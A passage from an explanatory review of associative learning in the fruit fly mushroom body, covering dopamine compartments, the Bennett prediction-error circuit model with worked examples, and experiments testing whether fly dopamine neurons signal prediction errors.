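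Published counts of the compartments differ. Li and colleagues count 15, five in each of three groups of lobes. Takemura, Aso and colleagues (2017), in *A connectome of a learning and memory center*, count 16, probably because they include a spot in the stalk leading to the lobes, where another output neuron and dopamine neuron meet the Kenyon cells. Both papers count 20 types of dopamine neuron in the adult mushroom body, so some compartments must have more than one type. Fly larvae have a smaller mushroom body with 11 compartments, and dopamine neurons reach only eight of them.

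Takemura and colleagues reconstructed one lobe with three compartments. The compartment at the tip has two dopamine neurons and the one at the base has 16, while both have two output neurons. They found that each of the lobe's 949 Kenyon cells connects to output neurons in every compartment, so the same smell pattern reaches all three, and each can store its own memory of the smell. Which Kenyon cells were active determines which smell the memory is about, and which compartment received dopamine seems to determine whether the smell becomes attractive or repellent.

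Compartments also differ in how fast their memories form and fade. The dopamine neurons at the base of this lobe are important for lasting memories of nourishing food, which may partly explain why flies remember a smell for longer after digestible sugar than after arabinose.

### Why dopamine weakens connections

When dopamine arrives just after a Kenyon cell has fired, it usually weakens the connection between that cell and the output neuron. Newcomers usually expect the opposite, that learning strengthens connections and so makes the smell better at triggering escape. Webb recounts that early computer models of the mushroom body relied on the same assumption.

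Shock and sugar teach a fly opposite responses to a smell because they act on output neurons with opposite effects. In an untrained fly, a new smell activates both approach and avoidance neurons, and their effects roughly cancel. Shock weakens the approach neurons' response to the smell, so the avoidance neurons have the stronger effect.

| | Sugar | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons that fire | Mostly the PAM cluster | Mostly the PPL1 cluster |
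| Connections that weaken | From active Kenyon cells to avoidance neurons | From active Kenyon cells to approach neurons |
| Effect when the smell returns | The fly approaches | The fly avoids |

Suppose the output neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance both respond to a smell at 10 spikes per second. If training with shock reduces the approach neurons' response to 4, the balance shifts toward avoidance and the fly turns away, without the avoidance neurons having to fire any faster.

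The rule also doesn't fit the slogan "neurons that fire together wire together", because experiments suggest that learning depends on Kenyon cell activity and dopamine, and can occur even if the output neuron stays silent. This lets the fly learn from events without first making the correct response.

Takemura and colleagues found that only 6% of the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons receive a direct synapse from a dopamine neuron, so dopamine probably reaches most of the others by diffusing. They also found that dopamine neurons connect directly to output neurons. Activating the dopamine neurons excited the output neurons slowly and could weaken the recall of a memory, so dopamine affects behaviour in ways beyond its role in learning.

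#### Why the order matters

The connection weakens when dopamine follows the smell. In some experiments, activating dopamine neurons before a smell instead of after it produced a memory of the opposite value. A punishment signal that ends just before a smell appears can thus make the smell attractive, perhaps because the smell then marks the end of danger. Tully and Quinn's flies learned nothing when the shocks came before the smell, so the effect must depend on the details of the training.

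Dopamine can also arrive after the smell has gone. One explanation for how the fly can still learn is that each active Kenyon cell leaves a temporary trace at its connections, called an *eligibility trace*, and dopamine changes only connections that still carry the trace. Jürgensen, Sakagiannis and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error drives associative learning and conditioned behavior in a spiking model*, simulated this in a model larva. They presented a smell and a reward for 30 seconds each and repeated the pairing three times, starting the reward between zero and two minutes after the smell. The simulated larva learned most when the reward started 10 to 30 seconds after the smell did, and learned nothing at long delays.

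Real larvae behave similarly, though their trace seems to last slightly longer. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a short delay is better than complete overlap. Such a trace would explain why no learning occurs when shock comes before smell, but it cannot by itself explain why a smell sometimes becomes attractive after punishment. That requires another process that strengthens connections.

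### Replacing sugar or shock with light

If dopamine signals that something good or bad has happened, then switching on the right dopamine neurons should train a fly as well as sugar or shock does. Fly larvae are convenient for testing this because only eight of their roughly 120 dopamine neurons reach the mushroom body. Four of these signal sugar and the other four signal various kinds of punishment.

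Weber, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila*, bred larvae whose dopamine neurons contained a light-sensitive channel, so that blue light made the neurons fire. The larvae smelled one odor under blue light and another in the dark, and then chose between the two. When the light activated punishment neurons, the larvae later avoided the odor paired with it, although nothing harmful had happened to them. One training trial was enough. Genetic controls did not learn this avoidance. Activating reward neurons in the same way made larvae prefer the odor. Experiments on adult flies, some using a channel that opens when warmed, gave matching results.

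The genetic method for reaching all four punishment neurons also labels about a hundred others, so Weber and colleagues then tested the neurons in smaller groups and individually. Two of them, DAN-f1 and DAN-g1, could substitute for punishment. DAN-g1 responded to very salty water, which larvae avoid, but DAN-f1 did not. Earlier work had shown that neurons sensitive to injury activate both DAN-f1 and DAN-g1. So the larva appears to have several inherited evaluators for harm, each responding to a partly different set of dangers.

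Silencing dopamine neurons during training with salt weakened the memory but did not abolish it. The larvae used this memory only if there was salt in the dish during the test, probably because avoiding the smell helps only when there is salt to escape from. This is another case in which an animal's prediction doesn't determine its behaviour by itself.

The light experiments are strong evidence that dopamine can cause learning, but much weaker evidence about what the dopamine neurons normally signal. If light forced it to fire, a neuron that normally fires at every shock would teach the larva to avoid a smell, and so would one that normally fires only when a shock is worse than predicted. Knowing what else feeds into the dopamine neurons helps distinguish these two possibilities.

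### Feedback from output neurons to dopamine neurons

To compute a reinforcement prediction error, a neuron needs one input for the reward or punishment the animal receives and another for what the animal predicted. Dopamine neurons get the first from the senses. They could get the second from the output neurons, whose combined activity reflects what the fly has learned about a smell.

*The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body*, an anatomical survey of adult flies, reports that output neurons send their fibres to five areas outside the lobes, and that the input branches of dopamine neurons overlap those fibres in four of these areas. But overlapping branches do not always connect. In *Recurrent architecture for adaptive regulation of learning in the insect brain*, Eschbach and colleagues (2020) traced the synapses in a larva and found 61 pairs of neurons that carry signals from output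 neurons back to dopamine neurons and other teaching neurons, in one or two steps. According to Webb, this feedback can supply more than half of the input to a larval dopamine neuron's branches. *Frozen algorithms*, a review of learning circuits, also puts the share at over half for many of the larva's teaching neurons.

Most of these pathways link reward compartments with punishment compartments. Eschbach and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons receive inhibition from their own compartment and excitation from compartments of opposite value. These neurons could combine what the larva has learned about reward and punishment. Direct feedback is less uniform in the adult. In one well-studied reward compartment, only one subtype of dopamine neuron receives it.

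Experiments on adult flies also suggest that the feedback can cause learning. Activating certain avoidance neurons during a smell made the flies approach that smell later, even though they had received no sugar. This may be because the avoidance neurons excite reward dopamine neurons, which then weaken the smell's connections to avoidance neurons.

Still, feedback can do things other than compute an error. *Reward signal in a recurrent circuit drives appetitive long-term memory formation* describes a loop between output neurons and reward dopamine neurons that flies need to form lasting memories of food. Cervantes-Sandoval, Phan and colleagues (2017), in *Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons*, found that Kenyon cells also excite dopamine neurons directly, and that disrupting this input impairs learning. Loops like these might amplify or prolong a teaching signal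 without subtracting a prediction from it. Whether the wiring computes an error depends on the signs and strengths of the connections.

### The Bennett model

Bennett and colleagues worked out which signs and strengths would do it. Their model reduces the mushroom body to one approach neuron, one avoidance neuron, one reward dopamine neuron and one punishment dopamine neuron, plus a set of Kenyon cells for each smell. The fly's prediction V is the firing rate of the approach neuron minus that of the avoidance neuron. The reinforcement R is reward minus punishment, so a shock makes R negative. Each dopamine neuron adds up its inputs:

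reward dopamine = smell + reward + avoidance

punishment dopamine = smell + punishment + approach

"Smell" here is the direct input from the Kenyon cells, and "approach" and "avoidance" are feedback from the two output neurons. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the smell and leaves

reward dopamine − punishment dopamine = R − V

The difference in activity between the two dopamine neurons gives the Rescorla-Wagner error, which neither neuron computes alone. The feedback to these neurons is excitatory but has the effect of a subtraction. When the fly learns that a smell predicts shock, the approach neuron responds less to the smell and so sends less excitation to the punishment neuron, which then responds less to the same shock.

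Bennett and colleagues derived the learning rule that reduces the squared error fastest. It requires every connection to respond to both kinds of dopamine, but experiments in flies suggest that connections to approach neurons respond only to punishment dopamine, and connections to avoidance neurons only to reward dopamine. They therefore tried a rule that respects this anatomy:

change in w = a × k × (L − D)

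Here w is the strength of the connection from one Kenyon cell to an output neuron, k is that Kenyon cell's firing rate, a is the learning rate, and D is the firing rate of the dopamine neuron that serves the connection. L is a constant. The connection weakens when D is above L, strengthens when D is below L, and stays the same when they are equal. The constant is needed because both dopamine neurons receive only excitation. If L were just the smell input, connections could weaken but never recover, and the model would eventually predict nothing for any smell and choose at random.

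#### Three trials with a shock

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the smell input is 2, L is 12, and both output neurons initially respond to the smell at 10. A shock has a strength of 4, so R = −4. The learning rate is set so that each output neuron's response changes by half of L − D on every trial.

| Trial | Approach neuron | Avoidance neuron | Prediction (V) | Punishment dopamine | Reward dopamine | Error (R − V) | New approach response |
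|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 + 4 + 10 = 16 | 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 | −4 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | 12 | −2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | −3 | 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 | 12 | −1 | 6.5 |

On the first trial, punishment dopamine exceeds L by 4, so the approach response falls by 2. Reward dopamine stays at 12, so the avoidance response doesn't change. Over the first three trials, the prediction moves from 0 to −2, then −3, then −3.5, the same values that the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives with a learning rate of 0.5. With further trials, the approach response settles at 6, punishment dopamine returns to 12 and learning stops.

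If the smell then comes without a shock, punishment dopamine drops to 2 + 0 + 6 = 8. This is below L, so the approach response begins to recover and the fly gradually loses its aversion.

#### The limit on predictions

This version of the model, which Bennett and colleagues call valence-specific, can only make predictions up to a certain size. The approach neuron's response cannot fall below zero, so in the example the prediction cannot go below −10, which is L minus the smell input. If one smell came before a shock of 15 and another before a shock of 20, both predictions would end up at −10, and the fly could not learn that the second smell is more dangerous. Punishment dopamine would also stay well above L. For a shock of 15, it would remain at 17 however often the smell came before the shock.

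Reducing the smell input to dopamine neurons would raise the limit. But when experimenters blocked this input in real flies, the flies learned about 25% less well, though Bennett and colleagues caution that the block may have interfered with other inputs too.

Their mixed-valence version removes the limit by giving each dopamine neuron both kinds of reinforcement and both kinds of feedback, some of it inhibitory:

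reward dopamine = smell + (R − V)

punishment dopamine = smell − (R − V)

Now both dopamine neurons carry the whole error, but with opposite signs, so an unexpected shock excites one and inhibits the other. The change in each connection depends on the difference between the two kinds of dopamine, so a shock weakens the smell's connections to the approach neuron and strengthens its connections to the avoidance neuron. After the approach neuron's response falls to zero, the avoidance neuron's response can keep rising, so the prediction can match a shock of any size. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so a fly that learned this way would still have a limit on the size of shock it could predict, but a higher one.

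The smell input now gives both neurons a baseline firing rate, which they need in order to signal by firing less. Without the input, only the neuron that the error excites can respond, so learning slows but doesn't stop. This agrees better with the experiment in which blocking the input made learning somewhat worse.

The improvement depends on three connections or effects that researchers have not established in adult flies. Reward must inhibit punishment dopamine neurons and vice versa, output neurons must inhibit dopamine neurons of the same value through intermediate cells, and each connection must be sensitive to both kinds of dopamine. Some evidence supports the first. Recordings in several adult compartments show reinforcement inhibiting dopamine neurons, and Weber and colleagues saw the larva's reward neurons become less active when it tasted strong salt. The larval wiring described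 by Eschbach and colleagues partly supports the second.

#### How well does it fit the experiments?

Bennett and colleagues compared both versions with 439 behavioural experiments from 14 earlier studies, in which researchers had activated or silenced particular neurons during training or testing. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.68 for the valence-specific version and 0.65 for the mixed-valence one. These correlations are respectable for such simple models, but both models leave more than half of the variation unexplained, and the results are too close to favour either version overall.

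In one of the more informative experiments, researchers silenced certain approach neurons during training with sugar but not during the test, and the flies learned almost normally. The mixed-valence version of the model reproduced this result, but in the valence-specific version the learned attraction was much weaker.

Experiments that replace reinforcement with direct activation of dopamine neurons provided another test of the model. For the mixed-valence version, Bennett and colleagues first tried a rule that made each connection respond to only one kind of dopamine. Under this rule, pairing a smell with activation of the reward neuron created a weak attraction that disappeared with more pairings. It disappeared because the model began to predict a reward that never arrived, which excited the punishment neuron and undid the learning. Real flies form strong and lasting memories in such experiments,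 so Bennett and colleagues made the connections respond to both kinds of dopamine.

The model could also explain why the evidence of blocking in insects is weak. Suppose a fly learns that smell X brings sugar and then meets a mixture of X and Y with the same sugar. If the mixture activates different Kenyon cells from X alone, the fly does not fully recognise X, so it predicts less sugar than it gets and learns about Y. When Bennett and colleagues scrambled the Kenyon cell response to X within the mixture, their error-based model learned about Y too. Experiments that combine different senses should avoid much of this problem, and Webb reports that crickets show blocking when the two cues involve different senses.

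The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute with blocking experiments. Scrambling the response to Y instead produces apparent blocking in the model when none has occurred, because the fly fails to recognise Y in the test. Adjusting the two amounts of scrambling can produce almost any degree of blocking. Measuring those amounts would require recordings of the Kenyon cells' responses to the mixture.

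#### What the model predicts

Bennett and colleagues list five predictions that researchers can test with existing methods:

- As a fly learns that a smell brings reward or punishment, its dopamine neurons should respond less and less to the reward or punishment itself. Both versions predict this.
- A very large reward or punishment should keep dopamine neurons above their baseline even after long training, if the valence-specific version is right. This would be hard to disprove if L adapts to the size of the outcomes.
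- A shock that is weaker than expected should excite reward dopamine neurons and inhibit punishment ones, if the mixed-valence version is right.
- Learning should change the responses of approach and avoidance neurons together in the mixed-valence version. If something prevents one from changing, the other should compensate. In the valence-specific version they change independently.
- Both reward and punishment dopamine neurons should affect connections to the same output neuron in the mixed-valence version.

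The third prediction has some support. *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila* (McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues, 2021) describes reward dopamine neurons that become active when an expected punishment doesn't come. Recordings relevant to the first prediction have been harder to interpret.

The model treats each trial as a single moment, so it cannot reproduce the effects of presenting dopamine before or after a smell. It also assumes that the mushroom body only predicts reinforcement, which leaves out the dopamine neurons that respond to the fly's own movement.

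### Other circuits that compute an error

The Bennett model is one of several that use feedback from output neurons to compute an error, and these models differ on what happens when a fly unlearns something. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* (Springer and Nawrot, 2021) models the adult fly trial by trial, with 2,000 Kenyon cells, four output neurons and two dopamine neurons. In its circuit, an approach neuron inhibits an avoidance neuron, which excites the reward dopamine neuron. After training with shock, the smell excites the approach neuron less, so the avoidance neuron is less inhibited and excites the reward neuron more. If the smell then returns without shock, the reward dopamine weakens the smell's connections to the avoidance neuron.

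The simulated fly ends up with two opposing memories, as real flies seem to. The model also learns a lot from a single pairing, as flies can.

Jürgensen and colleagues simulated a larva in continuous time, with individual spikes, instead of trial by trial. Their circuit has 72 Kenyon cells, and each of its two dopamine neurons receives excitation from one output neuron and inhibition from the other. Unlearning also works differently, because whenever a smell makes an output neuron fire, all the connections from Kenyon cells to that neuron drift back towards their original strength. This includes connections the smell did not activate, and it gradually erases the memory. Training on a second smell should therefore weaken the memory of the first, which researchers could test in larvae.

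Jürgensen and colleagues connected their model to a simulated body that crawled around a virtual dish, and compared its behavior with that of real larvae. Longer training with sugar and smell together did not make the real larvae like the smell more than short training did. Larvae that received the sugar and the smell at separate times gradually lost interest in the smell. The model matched both results only when the simulated larvae started with a learned liking for the smell. Larvae often do like smells before training, but needing this extra assumption makes the match less impressive.

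*Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* starts from the observation that real dopamine neurons behave in many different ways. Its network has 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 neurons that carry feedback between them. The dopamine neurons take on varied roles instead of all carrying the same error signal, so a brain might learn from errors even if few of its dopamine neurons show a textbook error signal.

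Jürgensen and colleagues also switched off the feedback in their simulated larvae. Learning then climbed steeply until the avoidance neuron stopped firing, whereas with feedback it had levelled off at a point that depended on the size of the reward. They suggest testing this in living animals by blocking the feedback from output neurons to dopamine neurons and checking whether learning still levels off according to the size of the reward.

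## Do fly dopamine neurons signal prediction errors?

Feedback from output neurons would let a fly's dopamine neurons compare what the fly predicted with what happened. When Bennett and colleagues published their model in 2021, they acknowledged that the evidence for such a comparison was only indirect, and that researchers typically took the dopamine neurons of the mushroom body to signal reward or punishment itself. Experiments have given mixed results, partly because a neuron's activity can resemble an error signal in some ways without being one.

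### Five tests for an error signal

Consider a punishment dopamine neuron in a fly that is learning that a smell brings shock. If the neuron signals a temporal-difference error, it should pass five tests:

1. It responds less and less to the shock as the fly learns to expect it.
2. It comes to respond to the smell.
3. Its activity falls below the resting level when an expected shock does not come.
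4. It responds more to a shock that is worse than the fly expected.
5. Its activity at these moments affects what the fly learns.

Two simpler kinds of neuron would pass some of these tests. One responds only to the shock. The other responds to the shock and to any smell that predicts it, but doesn't subtract the predicted shock from the actual one.

| Event | Shock only | Shock plus prediction | Prediction error |
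|---|---|---|---|
| Smell that predicts shock | No response | Response | Response |
| Shock that the fly expects | Full response | Full response | Little or no response |
| Expected shock does not come | No change | No change | Activity falls |
| Shock stronger than usual | Larger response | Larger response | Response to the excess |

A dopamine neuron's learned response to the smell is therefore weak evidence for an error signal. A larger response to a stronger shock is also weak evidence, unless it is larger than the response to the same shock when the fly expects it. Training a fly by switching on its dopamine neurons doesn't satisfy the fifth test, which requires the experimenter to change the neurons' activity when an error should occur, for example when an expected shock fails to arrive.

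A real error signal might also be hard to detect. In the worked example of the Bennett model, the punishment neuron's response to shock drops only from 16 to 12 as the error falls to zero. A recording from one kind of dopamine neuron shows only part of the error.

### Recordings during shock training

The main evidence against an error signal comes from *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells* (Dylla, Raiser and colleagues, 2017). The researchers held flies in place under a microscope and measured calcium, which rises inside neurons when they fire. In each of six training trials, a fly smelled 1-butanol for ten seconds and, five seconds after the smell ended, received four shocks to the legs. The gap let the researchers tell a response to the smell from a response to the shock. Control flies received the same smells and shocks, but much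 further apart in time.

After a single pairing, the dopamine neurons responded more to the smell in trained flies than in controls in eight of the nine mushroom body regions that Dylla and colleagues examined. But their response to the shock did not differ between the two groups, and their activity did not change when no shock followed the smell after training. So the neurons passed the second test but not the first or third. An earlier study by Riemensperger and colleagues, which averaged activity across the mushroom body lobes, had found the same growing response to the smell and constant response to the shock. Dylla and colleagues concluded that these neurons signal how strongly a smell predicts shock, as in the middle column of the table.

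The result is a serious problem for the hypothesis, but the experiment had several limits. The genetic method labelled only a few of the roughly 120 reward neurons on each side of the brain that reach these lobes, and in most regions the measurements averaged several neurons. The number of flies per region varied and was as low as two. With a learning rate of 0.3, the error at the sixth shock should be about 17% of the error at the first, but in the Bennett example that would lower the neuron's response by only about a fifth. Such a change could easily have gone undetected in the smaller groups.

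A decline in the controls' responses to the smell also complicates the comparison, because it accounts for much of the difference between the groups. The trained flies' responses clearly rose in only three regions. Dylla and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure, a weakening smell or fading of the calcium sensor could explain the decline.

Another possibility is that the controls learned that the smell meant no shock. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* (Sen, El-Keredy and colleagues, 2024) reports that larvae given a smell and sugar at separate times came to like the smell less than a baseline level. This is *conditioned inhibition*, learning that a cue predicts the absence of an outcome, and researchers have also reported it in adult flies. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain it if the surroundings come to predict sugar, so that a smell without sugar produces a negative error.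 If Dylla's controls learned something similar about shock, the difference between the groups still reflects prediction, but less of it comes from the trained flies.

The growing response to the smell is hard to explain with the Bennett model. In that model, a smell that predicts shock excites the approach neurons less, so the smell alone should excite the punishment neurons less too. A temporal-difference error can explain the growth because it is calculated separately when the smell arrives and when the shock is due.

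#### Counting spikes

Calcium levels change more slowly than neurons fire, and calcium sensors often miss a drop in firing from a low resting rate. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, avoided these problems with voltage sensors, which show individual spikes. They recorded from more than 500 flies as the flies learned about smells.

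The punishment neurons of the PPL1 cluster were varied. Their firing reflected the value of punishments, rewards and smells, rising for some and falling for others. The version of Bennett and colleagues' model in which every dopamine neuron carries the whole error requires something like this. Such a signal needs firing that can both rise and fall, but a neuron that signalled only value would fire this way too.

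Two types of PPL1 neuron behaved more like signals of value than of error. Huang and colleagues traced this behavior to an output neuron that normally inhibits both types. Early training weakens this inhibition, and the two types then signal how bad the smell is, combining the fly's inborn response to it with what the fly has learned. Their activity controls whether a long-term memory forms.

This is close to the opposite of error correction, in which learning weakens the teaching signal. In these two types of neuron, learning about the smell lets through a signal that leads to further learning. Such a circuit could keep the fly from storing a lasting memory of a one-time event, which would be useful even if the fly already predicts the shock correctly.

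#### A better match outside the mushroom body

The closest match to the textbook pattern comes from a group of dopamine neurons called PPM3, which Choi, Srinivasan and Grover reported on in June 2026 in *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*. These neurons send their fibres to the central complex, a set of structures in the middle of the brain that helps to control movement, and are not among the dopamine neurons that drive learning in the mushroom body.

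As flies learned that a cue predicted something unpleasant, the PPM3 neurons' response moved from the outcome to the cue. The response fell when an expected outcome did not come and grew when the outcome was stronger than expected. These results meet the first four tests, all in one type of neuron. When Choi and colleagues put a gap between cue and outcome, the neurons also began to respond during the gap, in a way that tracked when the outcome was due. A temporal-difference model must track time in some such way to register an omission at the right moment.

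As the flies learned, the steady activity of the same neurons also shifted more slowly, across trials, to a new level. This shift followed the learned behaviour, and a violated expectation briefly disrupted it. Choi and colleagues interpret the slow signal as a sign that learning is becoming stable. A neuron with both kinds of activity does not transmit only R − V, so whatever receives its output must be able to separate the two signals.

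This conflicts with Dylla and colleagues, who also recorded dopamine neurons in two parts of the central complex, including PPM3 neurons, but found no effect of training. The gap between smell and shock might account for some of the disagreement. Choi and colleagues found that adding a gap delayed the fast and slow signals, and the learned behaviour, to later trials. Dylla and colleagues always used a gap and gave only six pairings, so their recordings might have ended before the signals appeared. Recording over more pairings with the same gap would test this.

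Calcium measurements alone cannot show whether the PPM3 neurons pass the fifth test, because activity that tracks learning could cause it or result from it. The signal could plausibly act in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the central complex. Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, found that neurons there take part in learning both with and without a gap, and that dopamine activity accompanies this learning.

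Even if PPM3 neurons do drive learning, their responses are not evidence that the mushroom body works as Bennett and colleagues propose, because flies might compute a prediction error in one circuit and use a different kind of signal in another.

### What happens when sugar or shock fails to come?

Experiments on extinction and reversal come closest to the fifth test, since they interfere with dopamine neurons when a prediction fails. Felsenberg, Barnstedt and colleagues (2017), in *Re-evaluation of learned information in Drosophila*, trained hungry flies with one smell on its own and another with sugar, each for two minutes. Three hours later, some of the flies were given the sugar-paired smell twice without sugar. After another three hours, these flies no longer preferred it, while flies given only air, a new smell or the other training smell instead still did.

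Felsenberg and colleagues gave certain neurons a protein that stops them from releasing their transmitter when the fly is warm. They warmed the flies to 33 degrees while the sugar was missing. Flies with silenced reward neurons unlearned the preference as usual, but those with silenced punishment neurons kept much of it. Silencing any one of four types of punishment neuron had no such effect, so several types probably contribute. Stimulating a group of approach neurons excited the punishment neurons, and silencing that group also impaired this unlearning.

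Conversely, the absence of an expected shock seems to teach the fly in the way a reward does. In Felsenberg, Jacob and colleagues (2018), *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction*, flies learned to avoid a smell and were then exposed to it without shock. Two exposures fifteen minutes apart weakened the avoidance, as did five exposures one minute apart, but two exposures one minute apart did not. This weakening, called extinction, depended on the reward neurons of the PAM cluster and did not require the punishment neurons that flies need to learn about shock in the first place.

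The 2018 experiments also located the two memories. After shock training, a neuron that promotes approach responded less to the punished smell than to the other smell. Extinction left this difference in place and also weakened the response to the punished smell in M6, a neuron that promotes avoidance. The fly's behaviour then depended on both changes, which supports the idea that its prediction combines two stored memories.

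These results look like an error signal, but a simpler interpretation is that the punishment neurons' activity copies the prediction. After sugar training, the smell drives approach neurons more strongly than avoidance neurons, and approach neurons excite punishment neurons. The smell would then excite the punishment neurons whether or not sugar followed. To count as an error signal, their activity has to be weaker when sugar follows the smell than when it doesn't.

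In one 2017 experiment, Felsenberg and colleagues trained flies with sugar a second time while silencing the reward neurons, and the flies kept their preference. If the smell had excited the punishment neurons as much as it does without sugar, the preference should have faded, because the silenced reward neurons could not counteract them. The sugar may therefore somehow reduce the punishment neurons' response. Felsenberg and colleagues conclude instead that reward neurons stop contributing once the fly has learned all it can, which also fits an error signal. But the preference may have lasted only because the second training session was too short to cause extinction.

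The 2017 study also found an effect that the Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't explain well. When flies met the smell that had never come with sugar, their memory of the sugar-paired smell became fragile. Chilling the flies immediately or half an hour later abolished this memory, but chilling them an hour and a half later did not. The memory needed both punishment and reward neurons to become stable again. Felsenberg and colleagues suggest that a large error causes extinction and a small one causes this restabilising. They attribute the small error to the flies experiencing only part of a training session. But the smell they met had not predicted sugar and none came, so the Rescorla-Wagner error should be about zero.

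Flies can even revise their memory of a smell when no smell is present. In *Re-exposure to reward re-evaluates related memories*, Warnecke, Schweizer and colleagues (2026) gave trained flies the sugar again without any smell, which weakened their preference for several smells previously paired with it. Only the sugar used in training had this effect, and the flies had not just lost motivation. The Rescorla-Wagner rule changes predictions only for cues that are present, so it cannot explain this result either. Warnecke and colleagues found that the mechanism differs from the one by which dopamine makes memories harder to retrieve.

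#### Which neurons respond to a missing shock?

To find the relevant neurons, McCurdy and colleagues recorded from 17 types of dopamine neuron in 151 flies, with 7 to 11 flies for each type. The flies received five pairings of one smell with shock, alternating with a second smell without shock. The researchers then swapped the smells' roles for two trials. Only the PAM-β′2a reward neurons changed their response to the first smell during the reversal. Their response had fallen as the flies learned to fear the smell, and it rose when the smell no longer came with shock.

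Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, even though one of 17 types might well cross the usual statistical threshold by luck. McCurdy and colleagues found the same changes in a new group of flies with the smells swapped, and flies that never received shocks showed no change.

When they silenced the PAM-β′2a neurons during the reversal, flies continued to avoid the first smell more than control flies did, and when they activated the neurons, flies avoided it less. In flies without shock training, silencing the neurons during a new smell made the flies avoid that smell, and activating the neurons made the flies like it better. So a decrease in these neurons' activity can teach a fly that something is bad, as a negative error should. Silencing them during the original shock training made no difference, which suggests that the punishment neurons alone can teach a fly to avoid a smell paired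 with shock.

But the PAM-β′2a neurons' response never returned to its pre-training level. Suppose a smell predicts −0.8 after shock training. Ignoring the discount for time, the temporal-difference error is −0.8 when the smell appears and +0.8 when the expected shock does not come. A reward neuron that carried this error should respond to the smell less than it did before training, then fire above its resting rate at the omission. If the fly then revises its prediction to −0.5, the neuron should respond to the smell a little more than it did after training, but still less than before it.

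The response McCurdy and colleagues saw resembles that last one, to a smell that is still bad but less so, and is not the burst that should mark the missing shock. It was also larger on the second trial without shock than on the first, whereas a prediction error should be largest the first time and then shrink. The smell lasted only five seconds and overlapped with the shock, so the two responses are hard to separate.

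McCurdy and colleagues propose that any increase in the neurons' activity acts as a relative reward, even if the activity stays below its starting level. Their silencing and activation experiments support this. But if so, the neurons signal the smell's current value, and the fly learns from a change in that value.

The proposed chain of events fits this interpretation. When the smell comes without shock, a punishment neuron that responds to shock stays quiet, and the smell's connections to an approach neuron recover. The approach neuron then excites PAM-β′2a more, and the extra dopamine weakens the smell's connections to an avoidance neuron. The increase in PAM-β′2a activity would therefore be an effect of the first step in unlearning and a cause of the second. The first step needs no neuron that detects the missing shock, because it only requires connections to recover when a smell arrives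 without punishment dopamine.

Flies seem to rely on different reward neurons for different tasks. Stimulating M6 and a neighbouring avoidance neuron excites dopamine neurons in the γ5 compartment. *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila* (2020) found that the γ5 neurons flies need to unlearn shock differ from those they need to learn about sugar. But McCurdy and colleagues saw no change during reversal in the γ5 neurons linked to extinction. They suggest that the brain handles extinction and reversal differently, even though the fly meets the old smell without shock in both. If so, flies have no single "better than expected" signal for a missing shock.

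### Evidence from behaviour

Flies' choices can also show whether they learn from errors, but not which neurons compute those errors. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, put single flies in a Y-shaped arena with clean air in one arm and a different smell in each of the others. When a fly reached the end of a scented arm, a flash of red light sometimes activated its sugar-sensing neurons, which rewarded the fly without filling it up. The smells then moved to new arms and the fly chose again. Flies whose Kenyon cells lacked a particular dopamine receptor showed no detectable learning, so the task depends on dopamine in the mushroom body.

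Each of 18 flies went through three blocks of 80 choices, and the chance of reward for each smell changed between blocks. Once a reward became available, it stayed until the fly collected it, so a smell was more likely to yield a reward if the fly hadn't chosen it for a while. The flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they received from each smell. A fly that got three times as many rewards from one smell chose it nearly three times as often. Monkeys, mice and honeybees do much the same, and the pattern is called the matching law.

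Flies took 15 to 20 choices to adjust after a change, and a simple rule of staying after a reward and switching after a failure described their choices poorly. They evidently combined several past outcomes. Rajagopalan and colleagues argue that the learning rule also uses the reward that the fly expects. In a simplified form, the rule is

change in w = a × k × (R − E)

where w is the strength of a smell's association with reward, k is the activity of the Kenyon cells for that smell, and E is the average of recent rewards. The association stops changing on average when choosing the smell pays neither more nor less than E. If that is true for both smells, they pay equally well per choice. For example, a fly that makes 60 choices of one smell for 30 rewards and 20 of the other for 10 rewards gets half a reward per choice from each. It has also made three times as many choices of the smell that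 gave three times as many rewards, which is matching. If the rule used R alone, every reward would strengthen the association and there would be no reason for learning to settle at that point.

This is good evidence that flies compare rewards with an expectation, but matching on its own supports only a loose version of the hypothesis. The expectation E could be one running average for the whole arena, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule uses a prediction based on the cues present. The rule would also produce matching if the brain subtracted the average activity of the Kenyon cells from k instead of subtracting E from R. The dopamine neurons could then signal plain reward.

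#### Blocking in insects

If flies learn from a shared prediction error, a cue that already predicts shock should block learning about a second cue. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015) report in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* that attempts to demonstrate this in fruit flies have failed. In one attempt, tethered flies in a flight simulator learned to steer away from a colour or a pattern to avoid heat. When the other cue was added, they learned it equally well whether or not they could already predict the heat. The two cues were about equally easy to learn, which makes it harder to attribute the result to a weak second cue.

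Early experiments on free-flying and harnessed honeybees seemed to show blocking, but later researchers attributed the effect in free-flying bees to other factors and found that it was not robust in harnessed bees.

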